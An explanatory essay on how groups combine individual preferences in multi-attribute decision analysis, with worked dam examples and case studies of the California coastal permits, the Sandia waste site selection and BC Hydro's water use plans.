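Kirkwood thought that summing the users' utilities was good enough for the manager of a shared computer, because the users worked separately and wouldn't notice who was getting better service. This explains why the manager wouldn't lose customers, but not why the inequality doesn't matter. People in neighbouring towns on a river would also notice if one town were treated better than another.

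### What a scaling constant means

Keeney describes two ways to set the constants. Either a "benevolent dictator", one person who decides on behalf of the others, makes all the comparisons, or a "participatory group" makes them itself.

For the dam, the dictator could be a river regulator who has to combine the utilities of the angler (person 1) and the finance official (person 2). She imagines both utilities at 0 and decides which she would rather raise to 1. If she chooses the angler's, k₁ is larger than k₂. She then looks for a smaller improvement for the angler that she considers as good as the full improvement for the official. If that improvement is from 0 to 0.5, then 0.5k₁ = k₂, and since the constants sum to 1, k₁ = 2/3 and k₂ = 1/3. With more people, she repeats these comparisons until she has a constant for each person.

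The answers are hard to give because the regulator has to imagine what 0 and 1 are like for the angler and for the official, and then decide how much each change should count. Kirkwood treats these as separate problems. Even if the host knew that both guests meant the same thing by a 6, he might still serve what one of them wanted because that guest was his employer. A school board might likewise give more say to residents with children in its schools. A scaling constant combines the two judgements. If two regulators choose different constants, they may disagree about how much the angler would suffer without fish, or about how much that suffering should count against the public budget, and they can't tell which from the constants alone.

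In his shared-computer example, Kirkwood tried to separate the judgements. He assigned a utility of 0 to service so bad that the system was worthless to the user, and 1 to service so good that further improvement would be no use. He assumed that each of these levels was worth the same to every user. He then suggested making the constants proportional to the time each person spent on the system, or perhaps the money they spent on it, and conceded that this was ad hoc. Money would be an especially doubtful basis in a public decision because it would give richer people more influence.

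### How a new option can change the winner

Analysts usually put each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. If they also give everyone the same scaling constant, they treat each person's move from worst to best as equally important, which is a strong interpersonal comparison and not a neutral choice. In the Mexico City airport study, this would give a traveller who would save ten minutes the same weight as a resident who would have to live with heavy noise.

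Scaling each person's utilities from 0 for their worst listed option to 1 for their best also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose two people are choosing among A, B and C. Person 1 rates them 1, 0.6 and 0, and person 2 rates them 0, 0.5 and 1. With a scaling constant of one half for each person, B wins with 0.55, while A and C each get 0.50.

Now someone adds option D, which person 1 finds far worse than C. On person 1's original scale, D would be at −1. The analyst rescales so that D is at 0 and A is still at 1, which moves B up to 0.8 and C up to 0.5. Person 2 rates D at 0.5, so person 2's scale doesn't change.

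| Option | Person 1, original scale | Person 1, new scale | Person 2 | Group, original scale, equal constants | Group, new scale, equal constants | Group, new scale, constants 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.55** | 0.65 | **0.70** |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | **0.75** | 0.67 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

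With equal constants, C now wins, although neither person has changed their mind about A, B or C, and neither prefers D to B. Person 1 has lost influence because their scale now covers twice as large a range of preference, so the gap between B and C on that scale, for example, has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.3. Someone who wanted C to win could cause this by proposing an option that person 1 would hate.

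The analyst can fix this by doubling person 1's constant relative to person 2's, which makes the constants 2/3 and 1/3, and B wins again. The dam manager's weight on savings had to rise for the same reason when the range of savings widened. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the original scale. Keeney allows a new option to have a utility below 0 or above 1, as D does in the second column, because the group's utilities for the old options then don't change. Either method satisfies his third condition, but rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 while keeping the constants equal violates it.

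Some theorists have tried to avoid having to choose scales. The mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that multiplies people's gains over the status quo and picks the option with the largest product. Changing the zero or unit of someone's utility scale doesn't change which option wins. Suppose the status quo is as bad as C for person 1 and as bad as A for person 2. Option B then wins both before and after D is added, and D is excluded because it would leave person 1 worse off than now. Kirkwood objects that one of Nash's conditions reintroduces a comparison between people's utilities, because it requires everyone's utilities to be equal whenever the problem can be rescaled to look symmetrical. The rule also measures gains from the status quo, so a town that already lives with pollution would have to bargain from that position.

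### Easier ways to make the comparison

Attitudes to risk make people's utilities harder to compare. The dam manager dislikes gambling, so her utility for 4,000 fish was above 0.5. Someone who cared about fish in exactly the same way but didn't mind gambling would have a utility of 0.5. If the analyst adds utilities, a plan that is certain to bring back 4,000 fish gets more support from the manager than from the other person, even though the choice involves no risk.

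Dyer and Sarin (1979), in *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, propose combining value functions instead when outcomes are certain. This avoids questions about gambles, and they claim it also makes interpersonal comparison easier. That seems plausible, because the regulator no longer has to separate how much the angler wants the fish from how much he dislikes a gamble, though she still has to decide how his improvement compares with the official's.

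In *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, Baucells and Sarin (2002) observed that earlier work gave groups little guidance on how to make these comparisons. They suggested that, rather than make the comparisons, two people compromise on something familiar, such as an attribute's weight, the utility of one outcome or the amount they would pay for an improvement. The analyst then works out the scaling constants from the compromise.

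In one example, two people care about money, the environment, and health and safety, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The first would give up 80.5 units of money to take the environment from worst to best, and the second would give up 53.8. If they settle on 74.4, only one combination of their utility functions implies that figure, and it gives the first person a constant of 0.84 and the second 0.16. Even if they meant only to agree on a price, they have also settled how much each of them counts in everything else.

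Baucells and Sarin extend this to larger groups by assuming that if two separate subgroups both prefer one option to another, the combined group does too. A group of n people then needs only n − 1 such agreements between pairs, provided they link everyone together. If the first person has agreed on a rate with the second, and the second with the third, the rate between the first and third follows, as it does with currencies.

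The constants also fix the compromise on health and safety, so the second person can't give way on the environment in return for a concession there. Negotiators often trade concessions this way, but the method doesn't allow this because such trades can lead the pair to reject an option that both people prefer. Baucells and Sarin therefore advise showing both people everything their agreement implies and letting them reopen it.

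A bigger worry is that a compromise need not reflect any comparison of welfare. The first person may have ended up with 0.84 by being more stubborn, having less to lose if the talks failed or exaggerating the opening figure. The method also assumes that every pair it uses can agree, which Baucells and Sarin admit is sometimes difficult. They mention a company whose marketing and research departments disagreed about how much an early product launch mattered, and say that the presence of the division's vice president greatly helped them settle.

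### Who should judge

In a public dispute, there may be nobody whom all sides accept in the vice president's role. In Keeney's participatory group, every member must make the same comparisons as the benevolent dictator, and then they must all agree on one set of constants. He concedes that sometimes they won't, and that "thus the model could not be used as intended". He argues that groups often make such comparisons anyway without saying so. That is a fair reply to someone who objects to stating the comparisons openly, but it doesn't help a group that has stated them and still disagrees.

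Such a group can use the theorems to work out which formulas are consistent with its principles. If it cares only about each person's expected utility, it should add the individual utilities, and if it also cares about how the outcomes are distributed among people, it can use a multiplicative formula. The theorems don't determine the constants in these formulas. Kirkwood has the decision maker set them, much as the Department of Energy had policymakers set its trade-offs. He also wants the constants stated openly, so that people who disagree with them can see how changing them would affect the result.

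With options A, B and C on their original scales, B is the best choice only if k₁ is between about 0.45 and 0.56. Anyone who thinks person 1's move from 0 to 1 matters a third more than person 2's should choose A. Asking the two people more about their own preferences wouldn't show whether that judgement is right.

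## Averaging weights or keeping groups apart: the California coast and Sandia

When nobody has the authority to set scaling constants, an analyst can average the participants' weights into a single model, or build a separate model for each person or group and compare the results. Peter Gardiner and Ward Edwards averaged weights in a 1970s study of building permits on the California coast. In the 1990s, Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico tried to keep people's judgements apart when it chose a site for hazardous waste.

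### Permits on the California coast

In 1972 California's voters put a state commission and six regional ones in charge of a coast that some 200 public bodies had regulated until then. The commission for Los Angeles and Orange counties soon had to rule on more than 1,800 permits, and its backlog sometimes reached 600. The new law listed factors for the commissioners to consider but gave no method for weighing them against each other, as Edwards points out in his chapter of Bell, Keeney and Raiffa's *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977).

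Gardiner and Edwards recruited 14 people close to these decisions, including two of the region's commissioners, several active conservationists and one major developer. They asked each person how conservationist or pro-development they were, and split them into eight who leaned towards conservation and six who leaned moderately or strongly towards development.

The participants first rated 15 invented applications for housing in Venice, a district of Los Angeles, from 0 to 100 overall. Each application listed eight facts, such as the building's height, its distance from the high-tide line, the rent and the share of residents' cars it had room for. The participants then drew value curves for these eight attributes and weighted them using Edwards's technique, SMART, which gives the least important attribute 10 points and the others proportionally more. People using SMART don't compare swings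 from worst to best, and Edwards admitted that they usually need careful instruction to give weights that fit the scales. Finally, the participants rated the 15 applications again, without knowing that they were the same ones.

During the process, participants saw their group's average answers and could revise their own. The researchers then averaged the weights and value curves within each group to make two group models. The table shows the correlation between each model's scores and the group's overall ratings, where 1 is perfect.

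| Group | First and second overall ratings | Model and first ratings | Model and second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation (8 people) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Development (6 people) | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The models mostly reproduced the groups' views, but their scores differed much less than the groups' own ratings did. In the first overall ratings, 12 percent of the variation came from the two groups favouring different permits, as opposed to one group giving higher marks. In the models' scores this fell to 2 percent. Edwards suggests that people who rate a whole application concentrate on what they feel most strongly about, whereas the model makes them consider all eight attributes, including those on which the two sides agree.

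That is plausible, but the second overall ratings make the result less impressive. The groups disagreed about as much in these ratings as in the first ones, although everyone had built a model by then. There is therefore little sign that people's own views had converged along with the two models. The study also involved no real permits, and Edwards knew of no public body that was even experimenting with the method.

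### What an average assumes

Averaging weights looks like a way to avoid judging how much each group should count. Suppose that n groups share the same value functions and differ only in their weights, and let w_gj be group g's weight on attribute j. If every group has the same scaling constant, 1/n, the group function is

(1/n) Σ_g Σⱼ w_gj vⱼ(xⱼ) = Σⱼ w̄ⱼ vⱼ(xⱼ)

where w̄ⱼ is the average weight on attribute j. Both sides add up the same terms in a different order. Averaging the weights therefore gives exactly the same scores as a group utility function with equal scaling constants, and it makes the same interpersonal comparison.

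In the dam decision, if a finance group gives savings a weight of 0.8 and a fishing group gives them a weight of 0.2, the average is 0.5.

| Plan | Finance group | Fishing group | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (all savings, no fish) | **0.80** | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Y (no savings, all fish) | 0.20 | **0.80** | 0.50 |
| Z (some of each) | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.55** |

The averaged weights select Z, although each group scores its own favourite 0.8 and Z only 0.55. Under averaging, the option with the highest total score across the groups wins, however that total is shared, so an apparent compromise such as Z wins only if it scores high enough. If Z scored 0.45 on both attributes, X and Y would tie ahead of it, although each gives one group a score of only 0.2.

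Averaging the weights implicitly compares the two groups, which is easier to see in dollars. The finance group's weights imply that bringing back all 10,000 fish is worth $2.5 million a year, and the fishing group's imply $40 million. The averaged weights imply $10 million. If the analyst averaged the dollar figures instead, the fish would be worth about $21 million and Y would win. Averaging dollars assumes that a dollar saved matters equally to both groups, while averaging weights assumes that going from no savings and no fish to full savings and all the fish matters equally to both. Under the second assumption, a dollar saved counts four times as much for the finance group as for the fishing group. Someone has to decide which assumption is better, or whether to use a different one.

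The average also depends on the ranges, even if everyone adjusts their weights correctly. If the analyst widens the range of savings to $100 million, the two groups' weights on savings should rise to about 0.98 and 0.71. They average 0.84, which implies that the fish are worth about $18 million. Y now beats Z, although neither group's preferences have changed.

When the groups' value functions differ, averaging the weights and the curves separately is no longer the same as using equal scaling constants. Suppose the finance group thinks Plan Z's 4,500 fish are nearly as good as 10,000 and scores them 0.8, while the fishing group thinks they are hardly worth having and scores them 0.3. The average curve gives 4,500 fish a score of 0.55, so the averaged model still scores Z at 0.55 overall and selects it. But the finance group's own overall score for Z is 0.60 and the fishing group's is 0.35,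 which average 0.475, less than the 0.50 for X or Y. The averaged model overrates Z because the fishing group, which gives fish more weight, also gives 4,500 fish the lower score.

Gardiner and Edwards averaged weights and curves separately within each group, so their group models could contain this error. Any error might have been small, but the correlations for the whole group don't rule it out, because the researchers averaged the overall ratings too.

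### When one set of weights is useful

Edwards thought analysts should average only some disagreements. When experts differed about how an option performs on an attribute, he compared them to thermometers that give slightly different readings of the same temperature, and he would take the mean unless the readings were far apart. He considered differences over weights "the essence of conflicting values" and wanted people to discuss them at length before anyone settled on a number.

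Another study in his chapter suggests that participants see it the same way. Michael O'Connor asked eight water specialists to help build two indices of water quality, one for drinking supplies and one for fish and wildlife. Most of them accepted the group's average curves but were much less willing to accept its average weights, even though the weights made little practical difference. Each expert's own index correlated with the average one at 0.92 or higher. Their reluctance is understandable if they thought of the weights as their own opinions and the curves as estimates of a fact.

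Still, a body that handles 1,800 permits can't hold a new debate about values for each one. Edwards proposed that the coastal agency debate the weights in public hearings, publish them and then use them to score every application. It would automatically approve applications above one score, reject those below another and hold hearings only for the ones in between. He suggested that the lower limit start at the score for leaving the land as it was. Builders could work out beforehand whether a plan would pass, and candidates for office could campaign on their own lists of weights. Edwards had no data for his guess that this might cut costs by 90 percent or more, but his argument for a single rule is sound. Its weights would come from political bargaining, so they needn't equal the average.

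### Choosing a waste site at Sandia

Sandia needed somewhere to treat and store contaminated soil from the cleanup of its old chemical dump. It invited members of its citizens' advisory board, state and federal regulators, its own staff and the general public to two one-day meetings, and about 20 people volunteered. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis as a Framework for Public Participation* (Merkhofer, Conway and Anderson, 1996) describes the meetings. Merkhofer had also worked with Keeney on the nuclear waste sites, where nobody outside the Department of Energy had supplied the trade-offs.

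Sandia used its own criteria and those of the Environmental Protection Agency to cut 156 possible locations to five. At the first meeting, the group agreed that a good site should protect people and nature, work as a waste facility, and make good use of land, money and time. Sandia's specialists led the discussion of what affects these objectives, and the others asked questions. The group then chose seven factors on which the sites really differed. These included the distance to the nearest community but not geology, because all five sites had similar ground.

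Before the second meeting, the specialists scored each site from 1 to 5 on every factor. At the meeting they explained their scores, and the outside stakeholders then scored the sites themselves on the same scales. Each participant then gave weights, using a method that tied the weights to the ranges of the scales. The group could therefore tell whether a disagreement about a site came from the scores, which were technical judgements, or from the weights, which were value judgements. Some of the outsiders conceded that their scores might be less reliable than the specialists', but all of them thought their values were at least as valid. One called his own weights "less arrogant" and objected that the specialists had given too little weight to distance from people's homes.

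Merkhofer and colleagues report that they didn't average weights or scores across individuals, because that would have hidden where people differed. But their published results are averages for several combinations of weights and scores, so a reader can compare the specialists with the outsiders but can't see whether any one person disagreed with the rest. Three of the combinations were:

| Site | Everyone's weights and scores | Specialists' weights and scores | Outsiders' weights and scores |
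|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 91 | 89 | 91 |
| 18 | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| 240 | 89 | 87 | 89 |
| 241 | 88 | 88 | 87 |
| 74 | 83 | 82 | 83 |

Site 107, a remote area where Sandia had once tested explosives, came first by a small margin, and all the participants said they preferred it. The specialists hadn't seen it as the clear favourite before, because it was clean enough that regulators might have required no further work there. The first and last sites were the same for every combination of weights and scores, but sites 240 and 241 swapped places when the specialists supplied both, contrary to the paper's claim that the whole ranking stayed the same.

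The exercise seems to have helped people understand the choice and trust the result. It is weak evidence that the method can resolve a conflict, because there was hardly any. Changing the weights barely affected the ranking, which Merkhofer and colleagues acknowledge helped. The earlier screening may have removed sites that people would have fought over, and the participants were volunteers.

Sandia later built the facility. Sandia National Laboratories' *Corrective Action Management Unit (CAMU)* (2008) calls public participation "instrumental" in this, although that is the laboratory's view of its own work. Treatment ended in January 2003. About 31,800 cubic yards of waste remain there under a cover, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Corrective Action Management Unit Post Closure Care* (2025).

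### What to do with separate results

Separate models are most useful when people can still invent new options. In the dam models, Plan X scores 0.2 for the fishing group, and the finance group would pay up to $2.5 million a year for all the fish. That suggests looking for a cheap way to restore some of them. Adding a fish ladder that cost $1 million a year and restored 4,000 fish, which score 0.5 on the manager's curve, would raise Plan X to 0.82 for the finance group and 0.58 for the fishing group. Both groups would prefer this version to the original X and to Z, though the fishing group would still like Y best.

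This plan would also score better under the averaged weights. But so would adding a ladder that cost $4 million, and an analyst who had only the average wouldn't notice that this would make the finance group worse off than under the original X.

*Public values in risk debates* describes a procedure suited to this kind of search. The analyst revises a common objectives hierarchy until every stakeholder representative accepts it, and the representatives then express their different values by weighting its objectives. The paper recommends using the results to invent options and negotiate. Multicriteria mapping, an interview method, goes further by letting each participant use their own criteria.

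Apostolakis and Pickett (1998), in *Deliberation*, tried something similar for the clean-up of contaminated land. They ranked the proposed clean-up methods separately for each stakeholder and identified the main reasons for each ranking, which included risks to workers, cost and cultural effects. They used these results to draft proposals for the stakeholders to discuss. After discussing the detailed results at length, the stakeholders recommended some new clean-up methods. Separate rankings can therefore be a starting point for a discussion that changes the options, although without a comparison group we can't tell whether the rankings led to the new recommendations.

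A group that wants to reach agreement may not have time to discuss everything. Pape (2020), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, proposes a way to choose what to discuss first. Each person scores the options alone, which gives a range of scores for every option. The analyst predicts the score the group would agree on for each option, for example the median, and works out which agreement would let the group drop the most other options without discussing them. If options tie, the group starts with the one whose highest possible score is furthest above the predicted winner's.

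In computer simulations with eight participants and up to 100 options, groups using this rule had to settle half as many options before finding the best one as groups that always discussed the widest disagreement first. Pape also adapted the rule to swing weights, where it saved only 8 percent, partly because starting with the widest disagreement already worked well with just five attributes. Public disputes are often about weights on a fairly short list of objectives, so the 8 percent figure is probably more relevant to them.

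The underlying idea still helps, because a group rarely needs to agree on an exact weight. The finance and fishing groups could choose Plan Z once they agreed that the weight on savings was between 0.45 and 0.55. But the analyst has to be careful about how they reach that agreement. At a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office, Pape showed participants the median of their scores before the discussion, and they adopted it for 31 of 35 options. He attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. If the analyst showed the two groups their average weight of 0.5, they might settle on it for the same reason, and it would be hard to tell whether either had been persuaded.

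## Setting objectives before options: energy and water planning in British Columbia

The Department of Energy's analysts began with five sites, and Gardiner and Edwards began with 15 permit applications. In both cases, the options existed before anyone asked what people valued. Keeney came to think this order was wrong, and in a 1992 book he argued for value-focused thinking, in which people first work out what they want and then use that to invent options. Energy companies in British Columbia took up the idea in the 1990s, and it came to shape how the province runs most of its large dams.

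### Finding the real objectives

The Puntledge River on Vancouver Island feeds a power station, and its rock shelves create standing waves that kayakers surf. When BC Hydro, the provincially owned electricity company, opened talks about the river, the kayakers' representative asked for more water in it, while BC Hydro wanted to send the water through its turbines. *Triple Bottom Line and Structured Decision-Making* (2009), BC Hydro's case study of its own methods, describes how a committee set these demands aside and asked what each side wanted to achieve.

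The kayakers wanted good waves in daylight, from Friday to Sunday, with enough notice to plan a trip. A trial with paddlers of different abilities showed that a wide range of flows was acceptable, and that the highest flows pleased experts but spoiled the river for beginners. BC Hydro also wanted to prevent floods, so it often released water before a storm to make room in the reservoir. It agreed to announce these releases on its website and to time them for weekend daylight where it could. It also promised one high-flow day each spring, on a date set weeks ahead. By its own account, it lost no electricity as a result.

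In Keeney's terms, more water was a means to the end of good kayaking. People who argue about means have already decided how to get what they want, so they may miss a way to satisfy both sides. The analyst finds the end by asking why people want the means, as with the car buyer's safety features.

The list of ends should be complete. To check, the analyst can ask people to imagine two options that score the same on every objective and say whether they would still prefer one. If they would, the list is missing an objective. The toaster family would have still preferred one toaster, because the other didn't fit their kitchen.

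The list also shouldn't count anything twice. Suppose the dam manager adds summer flow to her objectives, although she wants it only because it helps the fish. She gave 100 points to savings and 80 to fish, and now gives 80 to flow as well. If Plan Y has the best flow, Plan X the worst and Plan Z is halfway between them, Y's overall score rises from 0.44 to 0.62 and X's falls from 0.56 to 0.38. Y moves from last place to first, although the manager values fish the same as before.

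Finally, each objective needs an attribute, which is hard to find for an objective like ecosystem health. Gregory (2002), in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, suggests constructing a scale by describing each level in words. At level 1 of his example, salmon lose no spawning ground and the riverbanks gain conifers. At level 4, salmon lose more than 50 acres of spawning ground and the riverbanks lose more than 10 percent of their conifers. People can then say how much they would pay to move to a better level. But a plan that destroys 60 acres of spawning ground and no conifers fits none of the levels, and whoever assigns it one must decide how much conifers matter compared with salmon. The Department of Energy's scale for historical sites contained a similar hidden value judgement.

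### Merging several people's objectives

When stakeholders distrust each other, an analyst can interview them separately, draw an objectives hierarchy for each and then merge the hierarchies into one. Keeney, Ortwin Renn and Detlof von Winterfeldt did this for West Germany's energy policy in the 1980s, when nuclear power divided the country. They interviewed representatives of industry, churches, environmental groups and other organisations with very different views.

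Suppose we merge two lists of objectives for the dam. The angler lists healthy fish stocks, a steady summer flow and a quiet riverbank. The finance official lists savings, more power sales at peak prices and no fines for killing fish. If the angler wants the steady flow only for the fish, it is a means and comes off the list. Peak sales come off too, because they are a means to savings. The concern about fines divides into money, which belongs under savings, and dead fish, which belong under fish stocks. The quiet riverbank stays even though only the angler cares about it, because the official can give it a weight of zero. The merged tree has three objectives: savings, healthy fish stocks and a quiet riverbank.

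People who disagree sharply can accept the same tree of objectives because they agree only to measure each one, not to give it any particular weight. But the tree isn't entirely neutral, because the way an analyst divides it into branches can affect the weights people give.

Gregory found that shared objectives helped in a dispute over cleaning up the estuary at Tillamook, Oregon. Residents, government agencies and technical experts shared a small set of central concerns, though they weighted them differently. Many people at first refused to discuss trade-offs, but most of them agreed to take part once they had a workbook showing how each plan would affect the things they cared about. Several explained that they had refused because the process ignored their concerns, and that they did not object to trade-offs themselves.

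### Two energy companies

Keeney and Timothy McDaniels brought the approach to BC Hydro at the start of the 1990s. According to *Value-Focused Thinking about Strategic Decisions at BC Hydro*, they asked three people for the company's strategic objectives, arranged the answers in a hierarchy, chose attributes and elicited one utility function. Senior planners used the results on a range of strategic questions. BC Hydro supplies about 95 percent of the province's population, so three people provided the values for a company with millions of customers. The Department of Energy had similarly relied on four managers, but BC Hydro's utility function was meant to illustrate trade-offs and didn't have to rank a particular set of sites.

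BC Gas, another large utility, consulted more people. Its regulator, the British Columbia Utilities Commission, had ordered it to write a long-term resource plan that covered several objectives and involved stakeholders. *Identifying and structuring values to guide integrated resource planning at BC gas* explains that the analysts separately interviewed most of the company's senior executives, members of the commission and representatives of several stakeholder groups. They built one set of objectives and performance measures from these interviews. A joint process with several stakeholders then produced judgements about trade-offs, which the analysts used to design better plans and to score them.

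Interviewing people separately let each group name its concerns before it had to bargain over them. The joint stage still had to produce trade-offs that the company could use and that would withstand a formal commission hearing, where lawyers for outside parties examined the process and the plan. Commission members had also helped supply objectives for the plan that the commission would review. That probably made the objectives more relevant to the regulator, but an opponent could reasonably ask how independent the review was.

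### How the water use plans worked

BC Hydro had run its dams mainly to produce power, with less attention to fish, wildlife, recreation and nearby communities. By the mid-1990s it faced public controversy and threats of court action. In 1998, BC Hydro and the provincial and federal governments completed guidelines for "water use plans". Under these, a committee of stakeholders would recommend how to operate each facility, BC Hydro would submit a plan, and the provincial Comptroller of Water Rights would decide whether to approve it.

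The guidelines followed what practitioners now call structured decision making. Gregory, Failing and colleagues describe its steps in *Structured Decision Making* (2012): define the decision, agree on objectives and measures, develop options, estimate their consequences, weigh the trade-offs, then carry out the choice and learn from it. Groups often return to an earlier step when they discover a better option or a missing concern.

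A typical committee included BC Hydro, federal and provincial fish and wildlife regulators, the provincial treasury, local communities and the First Nation (an indigenous community) on whose territory the dam stood. The Jordan River committee had 14 members and met over 18 months, according to Water Power Magazine's *Finding the right balance* (2005). The committee for the Coquitlam and Buntzen reservoirs had 70 members, according to the Okanagan Basin Water Board's *Coquitlam Buntzen Water Use Plan*.

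Gregory and colleagues give these objectives and measures from one large facility:

| Objective | Measure |
|---|---|
| Fish in the reservoir | Growth of plants and algae at the base of the food chain, in tonnes of carbon a year |
| Fish in the river | Square metres of spawning habitat, and days a year when falling water strands fish |
| Wildlife habitat on the banks | Days under water during the growing season |
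| Power | Annual revenue in dollars |
| Cultural sites | Days of access a year |
| Recreation | Days a year, adjusted for quality |
| Flood damage | Average number of years between major floods |

The committee split into small groups with mixed expertise, and each group designed options that would be best for a single objective. A plan ideal for fish might be terrible for power, but it gave the committee ideas to combine with others. Specialists then predicted each option's effects on every measure and put the results in a consequence table, with measures down one side and options along the top. The committee discarded poor options, combined good features of others and had the specialists recalculate. The committee also stopped discussing flood damage once it was clear that no option affected it.

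Gregory and colleagues illustrate the narrowing with three flights from Vancouver to New York. Flight 1 costs $2,000 and takes six hours, Flight 2 costs $1,200 and takes five, and Flight 3 costs $600 and takes 10 to 12. They drop Flight 1 because it is slower and more expensive than Flight 2. The traveller then has to decide only whether saving five to seven hours is worth $600. The example is slightly too simple, because Flight 1 has the best comfort rating, and they can drop it only because they think the comfort ratings are too uncertain to use. A committee narrowing a real table needs to be careful about dropping options this way, since a poorly measured objective may still matter.

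### The Alouette River

The first plan, for the Alouette River east of Vancouver, dates from 1996, before the guidelines were finished. The provincial government had required plans for the Alouette and the neighbouring Stave River as a condition of letting BC Hydro replace the Stave Falls power station. A committee of 20 people disagreed sharply at first but settled on five objectives: avoiding flood damage, promoting recreation, keeping the river healthy and productive, avoiding higher costs for the province's residents, and staying flexible enough to learn.

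The last objective affected the plan itself. Nobody could be sure how fish would respond to new flows, so the committee's options included studies of the effects and a council of community and government representatives to act on the findings. The committee then reached consensus on the flows. *Democratizing Risk Management* (McDaniels, Gregory and Fields, 1999) presents the process as a success. *Negotiating restoration* (1999), a University of British Columbia thesis, agrees that it involved a wide range of people and that the agreement was carried out, but criticises it for overlooking existing community organisations, resisting public involvement in the technical studies, and showing too little sensitivity to cultural differences.

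A second committee reviewed the monitoring data in 2005 and 2006, and its consensus recommendations became a new Alouette plan in 2009. Under this plan, BC Hydro releases at least 3 cubic metres of water per second over the spillway from 15 April to 14 June so that young sockeye salmon can get past the dam to the sea. The plan's seven monitoring studies cover salmon, water temperature, riverbed gravel and archaeological sites. In 2020, more than two decades after the first agreement, Katzie First Nation and a sockeye restoration programme asked for more study of whether the fish get past the dam safely and how many enter the tunnel that carries water to the Stave system.

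### The Stave River

Compass Resource Management's *Stave River Water Use Plan* (1999) gives a fuller account of how a committee made its choice. BC Hydro invited all interested parties to join in the winter of 1997–98 and hired the consultancy Compass to run the meetings and analyse the trade-offs. Kwantlen First Nation, whose traditional territory includes all the facilities, sat on the main committee and on technical subcommittees. BC Hydro also consulted the First Nation separately about heritage, fish and wildlife.

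The members agreed on eight objectives by the summer of 1998 and generated twelve preliminary options. They combined and refined these over several rounds until two remained. The two options differed in how they would manage the reservoir, but both would manage the river below Ruskin Dam in the same way, because the committee had found a set of changes there that everyone supported.

Combo 4 would keep the reservoir's level steadier, to make the reservoir more productive for fish and perhaps improve the shoreline. It couldn't keep the level fully stable because it also had to send enough water downstream for salmon. Scientists weren't sure how much a partly stable reservoir would help. Combo 5 stayed closer to existing operations, with changes for heritage and recreation. It would also steady the reservoir, but less than Combo 4 would.

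The committee chose Combo 5, added substantial funding for monitoring, and called the new version Combo 6. Members who expected large benefits from a steadier reservoir got a study that might prove them right, with a full review after ten years. This approach works only if a study can settle the question and someone is prepared to change the operations afterwards. Failing and Bemister (2000), in *Finding a New Balance*, count formal plans to adapt among the main lessons from Stave.

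The agreement of June 1999 set these rules for the water:

- During the autumn spawning season, Ruskin's output stays steady for a week at a time, so that the river doesn't rise and fall with the demand for electricity. In spring, when young salmon emerge from the gravel, it stays steady for a day at a time.
- In both seasons the station may vary its output when it releases more than 100 cubic metres per second. An earlier autumn limit of 130 cubic metres per second no longer applies.
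- The river below Ruskin keeps a minimum level all year.
- In the main recreation season, the target for Stave Reservoir is 80 to 81.5 metres, but flows downstream take priority.
- About one year in three, BC Hydro lowers the reservoir deeply for six weeks so that people can study and protect Kwantlen heritage sites that are normally under water.

Compass summarised the expected effects, compared with existing operations:

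| Objective | Expected effect of Combo 6 |
|---|---|
| Fish | 21 percent more carbon production in the reservoir; slight overall improvement downstream |
| Industry | Better access to loading equipment; less risk of damage from spills |
| Recreation | More days at preferred water levels, but no boating in March one year in three |
| Wildlife | Slight improvement |
| First Nations heritage | Better access to sites and artefacts, and better protection |
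| Cost | Net gain of about $120,000 a year |
| Flexibility | A permanent management committee with its own budget |
| Learning | Much better knowledge of the reservoir and of effects on First Nations interests |

The net gain of $120,000 a year is $510,000 in extra power minus $390,000 for monitoring and management. BC Hydro later calculated that the extra power might be worth only $440,000, which would leave $50,000. Compass's claim of gains on every objective is fair on balance, but the table also includes losses. Besides the missing month of boating, the plan was expected to reduce spawning habitat downstream, although better habitat for young fish and fewer stranded eggs were expected to make up for it.

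Each member could endorse the package, accept it or block it. Accepting meant that the package met the member's minimum needs, even if they thought another option was better. Eighty percent endorsed it. The other 20 percent accepted it, mostly because they wanted a steadier reservoir. BC Hydro submitted the plan in November 1999 and records that the order to carry it out came in May 2004, nearly five years after the committee agreed.

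### Why most committees did without weights

BC Hydro's strategic study and BC Gas's resource plan both quantified trade-offs. The Stave committee instead compared the predicted effects and negotiated. Gregory and colleagues recommend weights only when a group finds them necessary and useful, and think that many environmental decisions can be made without them. They worry that a formula reduces the task to choosing an option, when the group could be improving the options. Some participants also take the word "analysis" to mean that outsiders are about to make the decision for them.

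Weights also become less necessary as the list gets shorter. The dam manager could choose between X and Z with an "even swap", a technique that Gregory recommends for simplifying such choices. Plan Z saves $5.5 million and brings back 4,500 fish. If she would give up $4.4 million for those fish, Z is worth the same to her as a plan that saves $9.9 million and brings back no fish. X also brings back no fish but saves $10 million, so she narrowly prefers X. She got the same result using weights, but the swap required her to answer only one question, about a specific number of fish.

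A committee that chooses an option by consensus also needs less agreement than Keeney's participatory group, whose members had to agree on everyone's scaling constants. At Stave, one person could support Combo 6 because it produced more power and another because it protected heritage sites. Nobody had to say how one person's gain compared with another's. This probably explains much of why so many committees could agree.

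Leaving the trade-offs unstated also has drawbacks. Outsiders could rework the Department of Energy's ranking with different trade-offs. A consequence table shows them the predicted effects, but they can't tell what trade-offs led a committee to its choice, or whether two committees treated salmon and electricity consistently. The choice may also depend on who was content to wait, since members who liked the existing operations had less to lose if the talks failed. Gregory and colleagues themselves warn that groups seeking consensus may settle too early on something vague and safe. Water use planning sought consensus, although at Stave the detailed table and the written rules made a vague agreement less likely.

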